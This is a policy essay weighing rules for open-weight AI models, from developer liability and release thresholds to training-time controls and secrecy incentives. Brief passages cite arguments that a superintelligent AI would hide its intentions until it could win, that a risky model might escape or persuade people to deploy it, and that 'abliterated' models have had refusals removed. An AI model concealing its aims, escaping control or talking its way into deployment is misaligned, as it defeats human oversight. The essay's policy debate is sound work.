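The case for leaving models alone starts from the fact that a model can't choose which data it sees or which tools it can use. In *Responsibility follows control*, Buytaert (2026) argues that whoever makes those choices should answer for them. Buytaert founded Drupal, free software for building websites. He holds the owner of a fraudulent Drupal site responsible for it. But the Drupal project controls how it handles security flaws, so it is responsible for that.

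More people share control of an open-weight model than of a hosted one. The developer decides how to train and test the model and whether to release it. A site such as Hugging Face decides which files to check and what to tell users about their origin. A software company that connects the model to a hospital's records decides whether the model can delete a record without a person's approval. Buytaert would give each of them duties that match what they decide, much as American law sets alcohol limits for drivers and requires bars to have licences they can lose.

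*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives a more theoretical reason to act on how models are used. It traces harm from a model's development through its spread and use to the first damage and its consequences. Society can intervene at the later stages no matter who built the model. For example, a company can defend against emails that trick staff into revealing passwords by hiding employees' contact details, training staff to spot the emails, and planting false documents that reduce the value of anything stolen.

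Controls on developers also become harder to apply as training gets cheaper. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and a company's claim two years later that it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of that. If costs continued to fall at this rate, the $8.4 million training run in the earlier example would cost $84,000 after four years, and a government would have far more developers to supervise. One company's claim is weak evidence for such a forecast. Bernardi and colleagues recommend adaptation as a complement to controls on models, so their argument doesn't support relying on adaptation alone.

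This proposal burdens open developers the least, although small firms that build on their models would take on duties that a hosted provider might otherwise share. Its main weakness is that some users will ignore every duty. A gang that runs an altered model on its own servers has no supplier to regulate, and it may be in a country that won't prosecute. CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face by searching for "abliterated", a term for models whose refusals have been removed. Supporters can answer that better defences also work against this gang. That is a good reply for hacking and fraud, but it is much weaker for a pandemic, and Buytaert himself would let a government block a release in extreme cases.

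### Permit release unless the evidence is strong

Buytaert would allow a government to block publication only if it had clear evidence that release would make mass casualties or comparable harm much easier to cause than closed models and other existing tools already do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger instead of moving the release to another country. In July 2026 he had seen no public evidence of an open model that made catastrophic harm this much easier, but he thought one would eventually appear.

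*Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (Brooks, 2025), an essay in the magazine AI Frontiers, argues that the burden of proof should fall on those who want restrictions. Ben Brooks, who used to lead public policy at Stability AI, argues that a risk estimate should reflect how much confidence it deserves. Governments don't restrict speech or electricity because of speculative harms, and he thinks a technology of similar importance should be treated the same way. Otherwise, he argues, open models will always trail closed ones, and small firms and public agencies will have to "rent their digital plows from a handful of companies", which he calls digital feudalism.

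In his August 2025 essay, Brooks wrote that even the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. That claim is harder to defend for cyberattacks after the advances of 2026, but his principle doesn't depend on it. He also accepts more oversight than the essay's title suggests. If necessary, he would require leading developers to get outside evaluations before release, share the findings with government testers and document their decision.

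This is close to the mandatory testing Amodei proposes, which others reject outright. The investor David Sacks called it a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences. Kahn (2026) replies in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* that many industries thrive despite safety regulation.

Permitting release by default costs open developers little beyond the tests. But the clearest evidence of danger may come only after publication.

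### Waiting for a first serious incident

Alexander replies to this objection. He expects open weights to be unsustainable in the long run, but advises people who worry about AI not to campaign against them now. He argues that voters and politicians resist preparing for a disaster but react strongly, perhaps too strongly, after a small one. Campaigning early therefore uses up political goodwill, and is worthwhile only where waiting for the first small disaster would mean acting too late.

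By this standard, he would campaign early about AI takeover, because a superintelligent AI would hide its intentions until it could win. He thinks hacking can wait because, although criminals might do billions of dollars of damage with open models, governments would act long before the internet collapsed. Bioterrorism worries him more, though the median number of deaths in the non-state attacks that Wikipedia lists is zero. AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them 1,000 times as effective, and he expects an AI-assisted attack that killed two people to cause a political panic.

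Alexander himself raises the best objection, which is that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI improves so quickly, that nobody might attempt an attack in the interval. Suppose AI doubles the effectiveness of attacks every four months. Going from twice to 1,000 times as effective then takes about nine doublings, or three years. If there is one publicly known attempt every two years on average, the chance of no warning in that time is e^(−1.5), or 22 per cent. If AI also raises the rate of attempts, as Alexander expects, to two a year, the chance falls to about 1 in 400. These rates are invented, but they show how much his reply to the objection depends on attempts becoming more common.

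A ban after the first attack also leaves earlier open-weight models in circulation. If the government took six months to act, effectiveness would nearly triple in that time on the same assumptions, and anyone could keep the models published during those months. The warning therefore has to come early enough that those models still pose a tolerable risk.

People who favour open models have their own reason not to wait. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Bengüsu Özcan, Alex Petropoulos and Max Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations warn that one serious misuse could end openness altogether. Alexander expects much the same reaction, but he is advising campaigners on where to spend their effort, so his argument doesn't show that a government able to act earlier should wait.

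### Require proof of safety before publication

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes making a model's openness proportional to its demonstrated safety, because nobody can recall published weights, outsiders can remove the safeguards, and the absence of a catastrophe so far is not evidence of safety. The paper also objects to leaving the judgement to each company. In 2025 Anthropic flagged a potentially high risk of weapons misuse for Claude Opus 4, while DeepSeek published the weights of a model that scored higher on a general index of ability.

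Most models would remain open under the scheme. A model that crossed a safety threshold but had clear scientific value would go only to verified researchers, much as UK Biobank controls access to its health data. Other researchers could work with it in a sandbox without holding the weights. If developers couldn't release a model safely in any of these ways, they would have to keep it private. Government institutes such as AISI would help set the thresholds and could ask for a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence.

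The choice between this proposal and release by default is largely about who bears the uncertainty. If releasing a model brings a benefit *B*, but also a harm *H* if the model is dangerous, blocking is better on average when the chance of danger exceeds *B* ÷ *H*. In the earlier example, where *B* was 100 and *H* was 2,000, that threshold is 5 per cent. A government that blocked only when danger was more likely than not would release a model with a 30 per cent chance of being dangerous, with an expected net loss of 500. A government that required the chance of danger to be below 1 per cent would block the 2 per cent model in that example and give up an expected net benefit of 60. If *H* were only 200, the threshold would be 50 per cent. A strict standard therefore makes most sense for harms that far exceed the benefits, such as pandemics.

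"Proof" also has to mean something less than certainty. Tests on modified models can reveal danger but can't rule it out, so a developer of a powerful model might never meet a literal requirement. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may not fit any tier, which would leave most of the world without access to them. This is the most expensive of the release rules for open developers, since they would have to pay for tests and run the restricted channels. Verified access also brings back the risk that one of many research groups leaks its copy.

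Critics say a ban on models that fail would be unenforceable, because anyone abroad could still download them. MacCarthy, who favours such a ban, replies that users need somewhere to get the weights and machines to run them on, and that Hugging Face and the big cloud companies are subject to American law. This argument is persuasive for a model the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which needs dozens of expensive chips, but much less so for one that runs on a laptop. MacCarthy concedes that the US would need other countries' help, especially China's.

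China may restrict some releases for its own reasons. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) describes draft rules from October on exporting advanced models. The proposed thresholds include 10²⁶ training operations, two trillion weights and a world top-ten ranking. If meeting any one threshold is enough, the rules would cover both K3.1 Pro and Qwen 3.8-Max because of their size. The draft was still open for comment when Moonshot published K3.1 Pro. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* infers from the release of earlier models, including Kimi K3, that Beijing didn't consider them an unacceptable risk. The rules could still weaken the assumption that Chinese companies will publish whatever American companies hold back.

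### Set conditions before or during training

METR makes the main argument for starting controls before release, which is that theft and accidents can happen before then. AI Futures Notes suggests that a model too risky to use, even internally, might also be too dangerous to train, because it could escape or persuade people to deploy it.

A government could require a developer to secure its systems before training a model worth stealing, leave dangerous material out of the training data, test checkpoints, and stop training if the results cross a limit. The chip controls Amodei proposes also act on training, but they apply to countries rather than individual models. He expects them to make it harder to train models beyond the reach of American law, including some that their developers would publish.

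Leaving dangerous knowledge out of an open-weight model from the start has an advantage over rules on release, because the developer may still be able to publish the model. Amodei mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio on modular training, which also aims to make safer release possible.

Nobody knows before training exactly what a model will be able to do, so a rule strict enough to stop every dangerous model would also stop harmless ones. A limit on computation would miss cases like GLM-5.3. Supporters can reply that security and monitoring could increase as tests on each checkpoint show more ability, rather than depend on a single yes-or-no decision. This works for a company training its own model, but not for strangers who fine-tune it after publication.

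### Do rules on release reward secrecy?

AI Futures Notes warns that the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act could widen the gap between internal and public models by delaying public release without slowing internal use. Governments would then have less time to react, and a company would gain power from abilities that nobody else can use.

How strongly this applies depends on what the rule covers. Suppose a developer expects to gain 30 from publishing a model's weights or 20 from selling access to it. A rule that costs 15 and applies only to open weights reduces the gain from publishing to 15, so the developer sells access instead. The public can still use the model and learn what it can do. The developer would keep the model to itself only if a rule covered both kinds of release and cost more than 30. Rules that apply only to open weights are therefore more likely to lead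 developers to sell access than to keep their models secret.

Some evidence suggests that restricting a model's release does not affect its development. AI Futures Notes says that US export controls on Claude Fable delayed its public release but not its development. Companies also choose to keep models private, so removing the rules wouldn't end this kind of secrecy. When the post appeared, Anthropic had been using Claude Mythos internally for four months without releasing it to the public.

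The existing laws are also less one-sided than the criticism implies, since the American ones require large developers to assess risks from internal use. AI Futures Notes similarly expects liability to delay release without affecting internal use, arguing that internal use causes no direct harm. The attack on Hugging Face shows that it can. A company that had to pay for such damage would have a reason to contain its agents whether or not it planned a release.

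A rule that increases secrecy may still reduce harm overall. In the earlier example, publication added 7 a year to expected harm, so a six-month delay avoids 3.5. The delay would be a mistake only if secrecy added more than 3.5 to expected harm, through an AI takeover or a concentration of power. AI Futures Notes suggests it might, but gives no measurements. The post also notes that refusals can limit biological misuse without hurting defenders much. Refusals last only while the developer controls the model, so this supports public access through a hosted service more than it supports open weights.

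The secrecy argument best supports making duties depend on a model's abilities and internal use, so that a company can't avoid them by keeping the model unreleased. These duties are harder to enforce than duties triggered by release, because a regulator may not know the model exists. They would require reports from developers and protection for employees who contradict those reports.

### Do rules on training concentrate power?

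The opposing worry is that rules on training will leave a few large companies in charge. Compliance has fixed costs, which are harder for small developers to cover. Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that open developers also earn less from each model and can struggle to raise money. If they give up, everyone else will depend on closed providers.

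A size threshold deals with much of the first problem. At the chip speed and price used earlier, a training run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $139 million. Spending $5 million on compliance would add less than 4 per cent to that cost, but about 60 per cent to the cost of the $8.4 million model in the earlier example. Exempting smaller models protects their developers from this expense, but regulators could miss a dangerous model. Brooks objects that such exemptions create a "regulatory cliff" for open developers that grow past the threshold.

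His best examples of unequal burdens, however, concern what happens after training. A closed developer controls who uses its model, so it can comply with export controls or limit its liability for misuse in ways an open developer can't. Both can secure a training run, filter data or test a checkpoint. Rules on training may still cost an open developer a larger share of its income, but they don't require it to control copies in other people's hands. By this measure, liability for what strangers do with published weights threatens open development more than a duty to guard those weights before release.

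The argument also assumes that open weights spread power widely. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024) argue in *Open-Access AI* that open weights don't democratise AI as fully as their advocates claim. The strongest models need hardware that few people can afford, and a few companies decide whether there will be a next version. But a hospital that can choose among several hosts for the same weights is still less dependent than one with a single supplier.

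Governments could offset the burden by paying for safer open models. Hedlin proposes that the US commit tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open models meet set standards of performance and safety, and pay only on delivery. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes letting leading companies cooperate on security without breaking antitrust law if they regularly publish capable open models after independent risk evaluations. Either plan could support competition without dropping safety conditions, but the developers with the most to gain would have a reason to lobby for easy tests.

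### The facts in dispute

Some of this disagreement is about values, such as how much risk to accept in exchange for freedom. The rest depends on four factual questions that better evidence could partly answer.

Where controls should begin depends partly on how likely it is that a model will be stolen before release. If theft is common, a rule that begins at publication can't keep a dangerous model from the attackers who matter most, so conditions on training become more attractive. Those conditions have less to prevent if theft is rare. Companies could help establish how common it is by confidentially reporting thefts and serious attempts to a government, whether or not anyone was hurt.

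How much developers would have to give up under early controls depends on whether data filtering lasts. If filtering withstands a well-funded attempt to restore the missing knowledge in a large model, developers could accept conditions on training and still publish. If it doesn't, it may be impossible to prove that the strongest open models are safe, and the question would again be whether to withhold them. Filtering has been shown to last only in small models under modest attacks, so neither side of the debate can rely on it yet.

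People also disagree about how soon rivals will match a model. Buytaert's second condition fails if a rival would publish a similar model within weeks, but a year's delay could be valuable. Alexander assumes that open models will stay about six months behind closed ones. AISI's cyber estimates suggest that the gap is shrinking, and decisions by the US and Chinese governments could widen or narrow it.

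The signatories and Amodei disagree most directly about whether defenders gain as much as attackers. The answer depends on how fast each can act. If software users fix half of their remaining flaws each month, a four-month head start leaves about 6 per cent unfixed. It would cover only a sixth of a two-year vaccine programme. Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 shows that an open model can help a defender during a real attack, but this is one case, involving an AI company. Data on how quickly hospitals install fixes for flaws that AI finds would be better evidence about cyberattacks. In biology, researchers can measure how long it takes to develop and distribute a vaccine, but they can't safely and fully test what an attacker could do.
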